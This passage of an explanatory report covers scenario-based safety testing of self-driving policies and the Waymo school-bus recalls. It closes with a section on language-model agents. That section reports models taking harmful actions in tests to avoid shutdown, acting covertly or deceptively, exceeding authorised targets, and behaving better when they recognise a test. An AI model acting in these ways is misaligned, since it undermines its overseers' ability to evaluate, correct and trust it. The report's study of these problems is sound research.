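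A generator can also overfit to the policy it is tuned against. Wu and colleagues trained theirs to choose where another vehicle starts and where it is heading, while an ordinary driving model controls how that vehicle moves. They tuned a separate version for each of 12 combinations of tested policy and surrounding traffic. On average, tuning raised the share of scenes in which the tested car caused a collision from 0.38% to 0.97%. They observe that the tuning mainly finds the failures of one policy and does not transfer to policies it wasn't tuned on, but they don't measure this limitation.

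If they are right, scenarios that reveal many faults in one car may reveal few in another. The same scenarios may also become less useful for a car after retraining, since its remaining faults could be different. A lower crash rate on the old scenarios would then show that the developer had fixed some known faults, but would not be good evidence that the car had become safer overall.

### How much more variety helps

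Research on video games gives an early indication of how many training examples a policy may need. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with software-generated levels. The agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and some overfitting remained even with 16,000. A follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), introduced Procgen, a set of 16 such games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between familiar and new levels. Both studies took the new levels from the same game and generator as the training levels, so they tested only for overfitting to exact scenes.

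*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a similar experiment in driving, where each scenario consists of a road map and the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. A policy trained by self-play on 10 scenarios collided in 25.2% of tests among replayed human traffic, compared with 2% for a policy trained on 50,000. If the improvement was steady, each tenfold increase in scenarios roughly halved the collision rate.

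Results improved further when the policy was kept close to another that had learned by behaviour cloning from 30 minutes of human driving. With 50,000 scenarios, this version had an at-fault collision rate of 0.7% among replayed human traffic. That differed from its rate among copies of itself by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without the human data. In self-play, the other copies of the policy are in effect a scenario generator, so the demonstrations seem to have reduced overfitting to that generator. These results cover collisions in general and don't show how well the policies handle rare emergencies.

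There is also some evidence that skill carries over to new types of scenario. In the motorway study, the policy trained on both kinds of scene did much better than a policy trained only by imitation in unfamiliar types of scenario, though these still involved motorway traffic.

More variety probably helps less when the training set contains no example of the necessary response. A developer could add thousands of construction sites with different cones, signs and vehicles, and this might stop PlanT 2.0 from relying on the cones. But if the car can get past every site, the training set still has no example of stopping and waiting for the road to clear. Developers can add a few blocked roads once they notice the omission, but other missing behaviours may be harder to notice before they cause a crash.

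## How can a developer tell whether a scenario set covers enough?

A large scenario set can still have poor *coverage*, meaning it represents little of the range of states the car will meet in deployment. Suppose one developer has 10,000 simulated cut-ins, all with a gap of 50 metres, and another has 500 with gaps spread from 5 to 50 metres. The smaller set is more useful for safety because a 50-metre gap usually leaves plenty of room to brake.

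### Three measures of coverage

*Parameter coverage* is the share of a parameter space that the scenario set visits. In the earlier grid, three parameters with ten values each make 1,000 cells. The 10,000 cut-ins at 50 metres reach at most 100 cells, or 10%, while 500 scenarios in different cells reach 50%. The percentage also depends on the grid. With only two values for each parameter, eight scenarios are enough for 100%. The measure gives every cell equal weight, including those that never occur on real roads.

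*Exposure coverage* is the share of real driving that the set represents. A developer can estimate it by recording real cut-ins and calculating what share fall into a cell that the set visits. Ordinary events count the most in this measure, so a set can score high without containing any emergencies. If 95% of recorded cut-ins leave so much room that nobody has to brake hard, a set made up of all those cut-ins and no others has an exposure coverage of 95%.

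The *exposure ratio* of a state *s* is *d*(*s*)/*t*(*s*), where *d*(*s*) is the state's share of deployment and *t*(*s*) is its share of training. A cut-in that occurs in one real drive in 10,000 and one training run in ten has a ratio of 0.001, so the car meets it far more often in training than in real drives. If the cut-in occurs in only one training run in a million, the ratio is 100. As its share of training falls towards zero, the ratio grows without limit.

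Let *f*(*s*) be the policy's failure rate in state *s*, and suppose it is the same in training and deployment. If no ratio is larger than *C*, then

deployment failure rate = Σ *t*(*s*) × (*d*(*s*)/*t*(*s*)) × *f*(*s*) ≤ *C* × training failure rate.

With *C* = 5 and a training failure rate of 0.1%, the policy fails in at most 0.5% of deployment. If one deployment state never occurs in training, *C* is infinite and this calculation puts no limit on the deployment failure rate, even if the policy never fails in training. The failures from that one state are still limited by its frequency, so if it makes up a millionth of deployment, it can add at most one failure in a million. The training results don't show whether it will.

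In reinforcement learning, the developer can change these ratios by choosing where practice runs begin. If every run begins on a quiet motorway and one in 100,000 leads to a cut-in at 20 metres, a million runs contain about ten cut-ins. If one run in 20 begins just as the other car crosses the line, a million runs contain about 50,000. The developer can also start runs in states that the policy's own actions cause. For example, a policy that has learned to stay in its lane will rarely straddle the line again, so starting some runs there keeps it in practice. A poor choice of starting points can leave a danger almost entirely out of training, as happened with the trap in Reddy and colleagues' navigation task.

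A developer could give every state some chance of being the starting state, which would make every ratio finite. But with a billion equally likely states, each would begin only one run in a billion, so the developer still has to choose which states to practise more. The starting states also have to be ones a car can reach, because practice from a speed and steering angle that no tyre could sustain is wasted.

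### Weighting crashes by exposure

Frequency also determines how much a failure in testing matters. Suppose a developer tests a car in two situations:

| Situation | How often it occurs | Crashes in tests | Expected crashes per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Once per 10,000 km | 2% | 0.000002 |
| B | Once per 1,000,000 km | 40% | 0.0000004 |

B looks much worse in the tests, but A is expected to cause five times as many crashes. Halving the crash rate in A would prevent 2.5 times as many crashes as eliminating all crashes in B.

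The plain average of the two test results, 21%, means little because it would describe the car's driving only if A and B were equally common. The average also depends on which scenarios are in the set. If the developer adds eight more versions of B with the same result, it rises to 36% even though the car hasn't changed.

The ranking could still be wrong if a typical crash in B does more than five times as much harm as one in A. The frequency of B may also be very uncertain. If a million kilometres of recordings contain B once, the 95% confidence interval for its frequency extends to about 5.6 per million kilometres, and at that frequency B would cause slightly more crashes than A. With ten examples in ten million kilometres, the upper limit falls to about 1.8 per million, and even at that frequency A would clearly cause more crashes.

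### Importance sampling

A developer could measure the total crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic and counting the crashes, but this takes a very large number of runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) puts the number at about 1/(*pε*²), where *p* is the probability of the dangerous event and *ε* is the acceptable relative error. If a car crashes in one of every 200,000 runs, estimating the crash rate with a relative error of 30% takes about 2.2 million runs.

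*Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more common in the test and then corrects for the change. Suppose all of the car's crashes happen in cut-ins, one ordinary run in 10,000 contains a cut-in, and the car crashes in 5% of cut-ins.

1. The developer changes the traffic so that one run in ten contains a cut-in.
2. In 2,200 runs, the car meets about 220 cut-ins and crashes in about 11.
3. Cut-ins are now 1,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, so each crash counts as only 0.001 of a crash. The total is 0.011.
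4. Dividing by 2,200 runs gives 0.000005, or one crash in 200,000 runs.

This estimate is about as precise as one from 2.2 million ordinary runs, because both contain about 11 crashes.

The weight of 0.001 is an exposure ratio, calculated for the test instead of for training. The estimate is right on average only if every possible crash has some chance of occurring in the test. If the developer leaves out cut-ins on wet roads, the estimate omits those crashes, and no weighting of the remaining scenarios can correct for that.

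Weights can also make the estimate unstable. A run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 13,800, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. One crash with a very large weight can then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng point out that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most of these methods handle only short scenes with few other road users.

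### Rare-event simulation

O'Kelly and colleagues used an algorithm to find suitable test traffic. They trained a group of MGAIL driving models on public recordings of motorway traffic to represent the range of ordinary drivers. Their scene had six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run.

The algorithm, called the cross-entropy method, simulates a batch of runs and selects the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 1%. It then shifts the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those in the selected runs, giving more weight to runs that are more likely in ordinary traffic. This makes the next batch more dangerous, and the algorithm repeats the process until it regularly produces the rare event. In the resulting traffic, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and the vehicles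 behind it drove 20% faster.

This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. O'Kelly and colleagues also report that it was 10 to 300 times faster per processor than real-world testing, but much of that speed-up comes from running the simulator faster than real time.

The comparison with ordinary simulation doesn't count the runs that the algorithm used to find the traffic. For one tested policy, the search took 500,000 runs and the final test 100,000. Using all 600,000 runs for ordinary simulation would have made the standard error for the rarest events about half as large. The method did better with a camera-based policy, where the search took only 20,000 runs and the final test had a standard error 60% smaller than that of an ordinary test of the same size.

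The result also depends on the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the true rate of cut-in crashes is about twice the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this but add that the method can still find dangerous scenes when the traffic model is inaccurate.

### Dense reinforcement learning

On longer drives, changing the traffic at every step would make the weights very unstable. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, change the traffic only at critical moments, when a trained neural network sets the probability that another vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, the other vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic.

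Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because dangerous events are so rare, a problem called the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful data before training. At each step, a formula estimates the risk of a crash within a short time, such as one second. The algorithm discards the states without such a risk, along with any drive that has no risky states, and joins the remaining states together. If one car cuts in and another changes lanes dangerously 2.8 seconds later, the two events become consecutive steps.

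Feng and colleagues first tried this on a simpler task, in which the network only had to make the tested car crash. Removing the uncritical states eliminated 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same learning algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

To estimate a crash rate, the network is trained with a reward of zero for a run without a crash and a penalty for a crash that grows with the crash's importance weight. The network learns to make crashes with large weights more common, which makes the estimate more stable. If it were trained to cause as many crashes as possible, some kinds of crash might become too rare in the test and get very large weights. A separate, fixed traffic policy generates the training runs. When the network generated its own, the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

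The table shows how many runs each kind of test needed before its confidence interval was within 30% of the estimate on either side.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
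| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

In the last two tests, a real car drove on a track and responded to simulated traffic. The comparison with 25 million ordinary runs relies on an estimate, because nobody drove them.

The two-lane motorway test has a better check, which is a comparison with ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million runs in ordinary traffic, and the car crashed in 0.000016% of them. In the trained traffic it crashed in 0.32%, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the rate of each type of crash matched the rate in ordinary traffic to within the test's precision. The same trained traffic gave an accurate result for a second driving model without being retrained, which is some evidence that it was not overfitted to the first.

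The speed-ups don't include the time needed to train the traffic. The results also match those from simulated ordinary traffic, which may differ from real traffic. Liu and Feng warn that for behaviour with a probability of around one in a million, even a small absolute error in the model can be fatal. The tests varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, two of the six groups of conditions in a common model of driving scenarios. They did not vary the weather, for example.

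Later work has used dense reinforcement learning outside driving, to predict failures instead of causing them. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated walking robot, with more than 10,000 safe samples for each dangerous one. Their method screens out clearly safe states, classifies the rest, then uses dense reinforcement learning to refine the predicted probabilities. They report better predictions than traditional methods, but both tasks are much simpler than driving.

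### What 3,000 successful runs show

A test without failures can still give an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that 3,000 independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^3000. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so after 3,000 runs without a failure, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

The limit applies to deployment only if the 3,000 scenarios are a random sample of the cut-ins the car will meet there. If somebody chose them by hand, the result shows only that the car can handle those scenarios. With a random sample, the limit applies to each cut-in, so if there is one cut-in every 10,000 kilometres, it means at most one cut-in crash per 10 million kilometres. The limit also doesn't hold if the developer keeps fixing the car and repeating the same 3,000 runs until all of them succeed.

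Even a valid limit on the failure rate may be too high to show that a car is safe. If each run is ten seconds of ordinary driving, a rate of 0.1% means a failure about every three hours. Feng and colleagues put the average American driver's crash rate at 1.9 per million miles, so a developer would need about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that a car does at least as well. Fatal crashes occur about once in 100 million miles, so showing the same for them would take about 300 million miles without a death.

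### Situations nobody listed

None of the coverage measures includes a type of situation that nobody thought of, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. Importance sampling doesn't help if the traffic model gives that event a probability of zero. A finer grid of obstacle positions would not have revealed that the *Fail2Drive* models had no fully blocked roads in their training.

Real driving includes situations missing from the scenario set, as often as they naturally occur. A random sample of real driving can therefore put an upper bound on the total failure rate without a list of situations, but only if the sample covers distances like those above.

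Recordings can also show roughly how much is missing. Suppose 100,000 recorded incidents include 50 types that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then puts the chance that the next incident is a new type at 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%. It can't predict what the new type will be or how the car will respond. The estimate also depends on how people divide incidents into types, because they won't count a falling mattress as new if they file it under "obstacle in lane".

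### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

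UN Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January 2027, according to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict reading of the rules, but it quotes the main requirements. Manufacturers must describe how they find and generate scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. They must also explain how their scenarios cover the conditions in which the system should be able to drive, called the *operational design domain* (ODD), and the boundaries of that domain. The explanation must include the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors judge the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests.

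The requirements that Foretellix quotes set no minimum percentage for coverage. The manufacturer chooses a measure and a target, and the assessor decides whether the coverage is reasonable. Foretellix calls this a pass-or-fail criterion. However, according to a March 2026 meeting report from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative said the draft relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests.

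Draft guidance would define coverage somewhat more specifically. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to judge coverage by the operating environment, the system's driving skills, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of these is enough alone. Another Commission proposal encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the revised text no longer refers to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A manufacturer could therefore follow this guidance without a calculation like the one for 3,000 runs. The guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, and another version was due in September.

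The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving is closer to a catalogue of scenarios. Its preamble, published on EUR-Lex, says that manufacturers and authorities need defined parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios. Industry standards may also supply evidence of coverage. One proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs would accept a coverage assessment based on ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation.

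All of this mainly concerns situations that somebody can foresee. A further proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would let the approval authority name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests, including tests outside the operational design domain. The authority's reviewers will probably notice some omissions, but they can add only situations they think of. For everything else, the UN rules rely on monitoring and reporting after deployment, which can add a missing type of situation to the catalogue, but usually only after a car has encountered it on the road.

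## What happened when Waymo tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses?

A developer can fail to make a car handle a situation reliably even when it knows about the situation and the law is clear. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis kept illegally passing stopped school buses after the company identified a cause and updated all its cars. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers approaching a bus with these signals on must stop and stay stopped.

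### The first incidents and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. The car had no safety operator on board. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

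Most of the publicly documented violations come from Austin, Texas, where the school district, Austin ISD, has cameras on all its buses. In a letter of 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code § 12-1-73*, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*.

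On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, for 3,067 cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a conflict between stopping for school buses and not holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The software already had the feature for making way for priority vehicles, but it caused the problem only after a release of 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do.

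Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix that prioritised staying stopped. It reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Waymo's account therefore seems to cover at most 12 of the 19 Austin violations. The others may date from before the new release was in wide use, or may have had another cause.

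Five of the 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which, according to the district, Waymo said that software updates were in place. But these five are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may still have had the old software. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations to 14 November or earlier, and Waymo finished installing the updates on 17 November.

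### Violations after the fix

Unfinished installation of the fix can't explain the later violations. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

Early that month, the district offered Waymo a car park and some buses for further tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes the four-hour session. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and did whatever Waymo's staff asked. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

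The best-documented failure happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was travelling towards a school bus on a wide road, in daylight and clear weather, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed the bus, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms and a fifth driver followed, but there was no crash.

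Another incident followed two days later, and the NTSB is also examining one from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars and replaces its earlier investigation. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software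 Fix* (2026), a second-hand account of the filing, says NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

### How much did the fix help?

Even if the fix helped, most of the incidents could have come after it, because the period after it was longer. By 17 November 2025, Austin's school year had run for about 13 weeks. Roughly 35 more school weeks, excluding holidays, had passed when NHTSA opened the query. If NHTSA's count covers the same two periods, more than half of the incidents would have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had fallen by 60%.

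If the incidents stopped at the end of March, however, those after the fix all happened within about 15 school weeks, and the weekly rate during those weeks could have fallen by at most about 13%. Both calculations ignore changes in the number of cars on the road. A lack of citations also doesn't prove that there were no incidents. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody catching the violation as it happens.

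The Austin school district counted five more violations between 14 November and mid-January, about six school weeks. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, it would have expected nine. If violations occur independently and the rate had not changed, the chance of five or fewer is about 12%, so the fix may have helped, but the fall could also be luck.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). In January, he called Waymo's safety performance around school buses "superior to human drivers". Neither statement included the rate at which Waymo's cars pass buses illegally.

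Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Hafezizadeh said that Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000. That is about 190 a week over 36 school weeks, and Waymo's 1.5 a week in autumn 2025 were about 0.8% of that. Waymo's cars therefore did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they did perhaps ten times worse, which would mean they made up about 0.08% of those vehicles.

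In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has not published that number, though Peña has spoken of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. He also said Waymo's cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure matters for overall safety, but it doesn't show whether the fix worked.

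### What might have caused the failures

Waymo attributes the Atlanta incident to perception, saying the car could not see the signals. The January incident partly supports this, because the car needed help to decide whether the signals were active. But it had already stopped for the bus by then, so perception alone doesn't explain why it moved again.

The recall instead attributes the behaviour to the car's priorities. This explanation is the most specific, and it comes from the people who can inspect the software. Such a fault can occur without a shortage of training examples, because a change to one part of the software can make an old rule apply in the wrong place. Koopman points out that if the behaviour was new, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict it well. Waymo's cars had reached 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that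 caused the problem. Waymo has not publicly said whether the cars that passed buses after the fix did so for the same reason.

The immediate cause of the 12 January incident was a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Better driving data would not have corrected that answer, though a car that recognised the signals reliably might not have needed to ask. Waymo had also designed its system so that one mistaken "No" was enough to send a stopped car past a school bus. In December, NHTSA had already asked for the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant may let a car proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its report describes a remote assistant's role only in this incident.

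The December session may have had too little variety for training. It used seven makes of bus, but a car park may not reproduce a side street in Atlanta or a five-lane road where other drivers ignore the stop arm. A policy trained on the session could overfit to its scenes and still fail on the street. But Waymo has not said that it trained on recordings from the session, and School Transportation News describes the session as a test. Its four hours would also have added little to the thousands of encounters that Waymo's cars have with school buses every week. Waymo could have generated more varied bus stops with its World Model, but it has not said whether it did.

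The session was also too short to test the fix thoroughly. If each of the two cars ran one trial every two minutes, there would be 240 trials in four hours. Cars that failed once in a thousand encounters would have a 79% chance of showing no failures in that many trials.

Koopman would expect a system trained end to end to struggle with fairly rare situations that have unusual rules, such as a stop sign mounted on a bus instead of a post. Training on recorded traffic could even teach a system to pass a school bus when it should stop, since five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January. But Koopman also warns against guessing the root cause before the NTSB finishes its investigation, and Waymo has not published how it trains the software in its cars.

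The case is therefore good evidence that failures can continue in a known, legally clear situation after a targeted fix. It is much weaker evidence about constructed scenarios, because nobody outside Waymo can tell whether or how the fix used them. To distinguish between the explanations, investigators would need to know whether the car detected the signals in each later incident, why it moved and whether a person intervened. NHTSA requested much of this information for the incidents up to December 2025.

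### Flooded roads and construction zones

Two recalls in 2026 suggest that the difficulty extends beyond school buses. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down. Waymo said in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, that it had responded the same day by restricting driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

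The other recall concerned closed construction zones on freeways. In six incidents in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into these zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. As with the school buses, more incidents happened after Waymo made changes, although the later ones involved cones instead of ramp signs.

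After the May incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began to resume it on 25 June, once it had started installing new software. In Austin, Waymo kept its cars running during school bus hours while it worked on the fix. Pausing them would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause, but it would also have taken the cars off the road for about eight hours each school day.

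## Does the same trade-off appear in language-model agents?

The training data for language-model agents also contains few dangerous situations. Developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers. This is behaviour cloning, where the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text. Most examples come from ordinary chat. They rarely show an agent that has real permissions, such as access to a company's email, and could reach its goal sooner by deceiving somebody or exceeding its instructions. Developers therefore build such situations, often called *honeypots*, and test or train the model in them.

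The gap seems to have mattered for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where the models could use tools, they sometimes took seriously harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame this largely on the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that good behaviour has to carry over both to new situations and to the tools and software around the model.

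### Training against covert action

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured *covert actions*, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters for the task.

The training scenarios covered one kind of covert action, in which the model has an incentive to break a rule secretly. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, learned to reason about a short written specification before acting. The specification forbids covert action and strategic deception, and requires the model to treat doubtful cases as violations. If the model can't comply, it must refuse and alert somebody. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the training data also included examples that discourage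 refusing harmless requests. These examples serve a similar purpose to ordinary recordings in a mix of driving data, because without them a model could avoid violations by doing very little.

The researchers then used 26 held-out tests with more than 180 environments, which different people had built independently with different methods. The tests included other kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance, in settings from software engineering to game theory. Few of the driving studies used such varied tests.

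| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of a test before | Mentions of a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The training made covert actions about 30 times rarer, so the models learned more than how to behave in one set of scenarios. Some serious failures remained, including cases where a model reasoned about the specification and acted covertly anyway. Further training in skills such as coding raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%.

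Deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in a separate set of conversations that resembled real use. OpenAI measured deception differently in this set, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why this reduction was smaller.

The 0.4% is a rate per constructed test. If one real task in a thousand offered a similar opportunity, the model would take about four covert actions per million tasks. Nobody has published how common such opportunities are, and the estimate holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use.

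### When a model recognises the test

That assumption may be wrong. Suppose a model acts covertly in 13% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If training taught it to recognise 97% of tests but changed nothing else, its rate of covert action in tests would fall to 0.4%, while its rate in real use would stay at 13%.

The models mentioned a test far less often than that. The rate of covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points for o3 and 8.4 for o4-mini. If the rates in the table cover the same tests, the models' stated recognition of being tested can explain at most 4.5 of those points for o3 and 5.5 for o4-mini. The rest would then have to come from better behaviour or from recognition that the models did not put into words.

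To separate the two effects, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed the thought that this might be a test, and rarer when they added it. Recognising a possible test therefore changes o3's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the original improvement this explains. Editing the written reasoning also can't remove a thought that the model never wrote down.

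A model could plausibly recognise a test without saying so in its answer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six openly available models. They measured how each model's internal activity differed between a prompt that announced a real user and one that announced an evaluator, and used that difference to score other prompts. Given a random benchmark question and a random message from a real user, the score from each model's best layer identified which was which more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

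The internal score also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Benchmark questions differ from everyday messages in style and subject, so the score may partly reflect those differences. Still, pushing the internal activity towards the "evaluator" side made several models mention tests more often, which suggests that the signal is related to recognizing tests.

Recognition of tests can increase without special training against deception. In an OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities, the share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. More recently, the news site Forkast reported that Apollo found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may only mention them less often.

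This uncertainty also applies when a test finds no failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, informed by a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, questions OpenAI's honeypot evidence and argues that Astra could be faking good behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

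### Scenarios close to the test or broader lessons?

Kutasov and colleagues compared narrow and broad training directly. They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to their honeypot tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. They then tried training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. In a third dataset, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the assistant itself had nothing to gain from misbehaving.

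The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions across three kinds of honeypot. A *token* is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, correct actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, actions with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Similar scenarios, actions with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
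| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched training on the largest set of similar scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also produced the best overall result in a broader automated assessment of behaviour outside the honeypots. Training on the similar scenarios lowered the honeypot scores without a corresponding improvement in the broader assessment, so it made the honeypots less useful as a warning.

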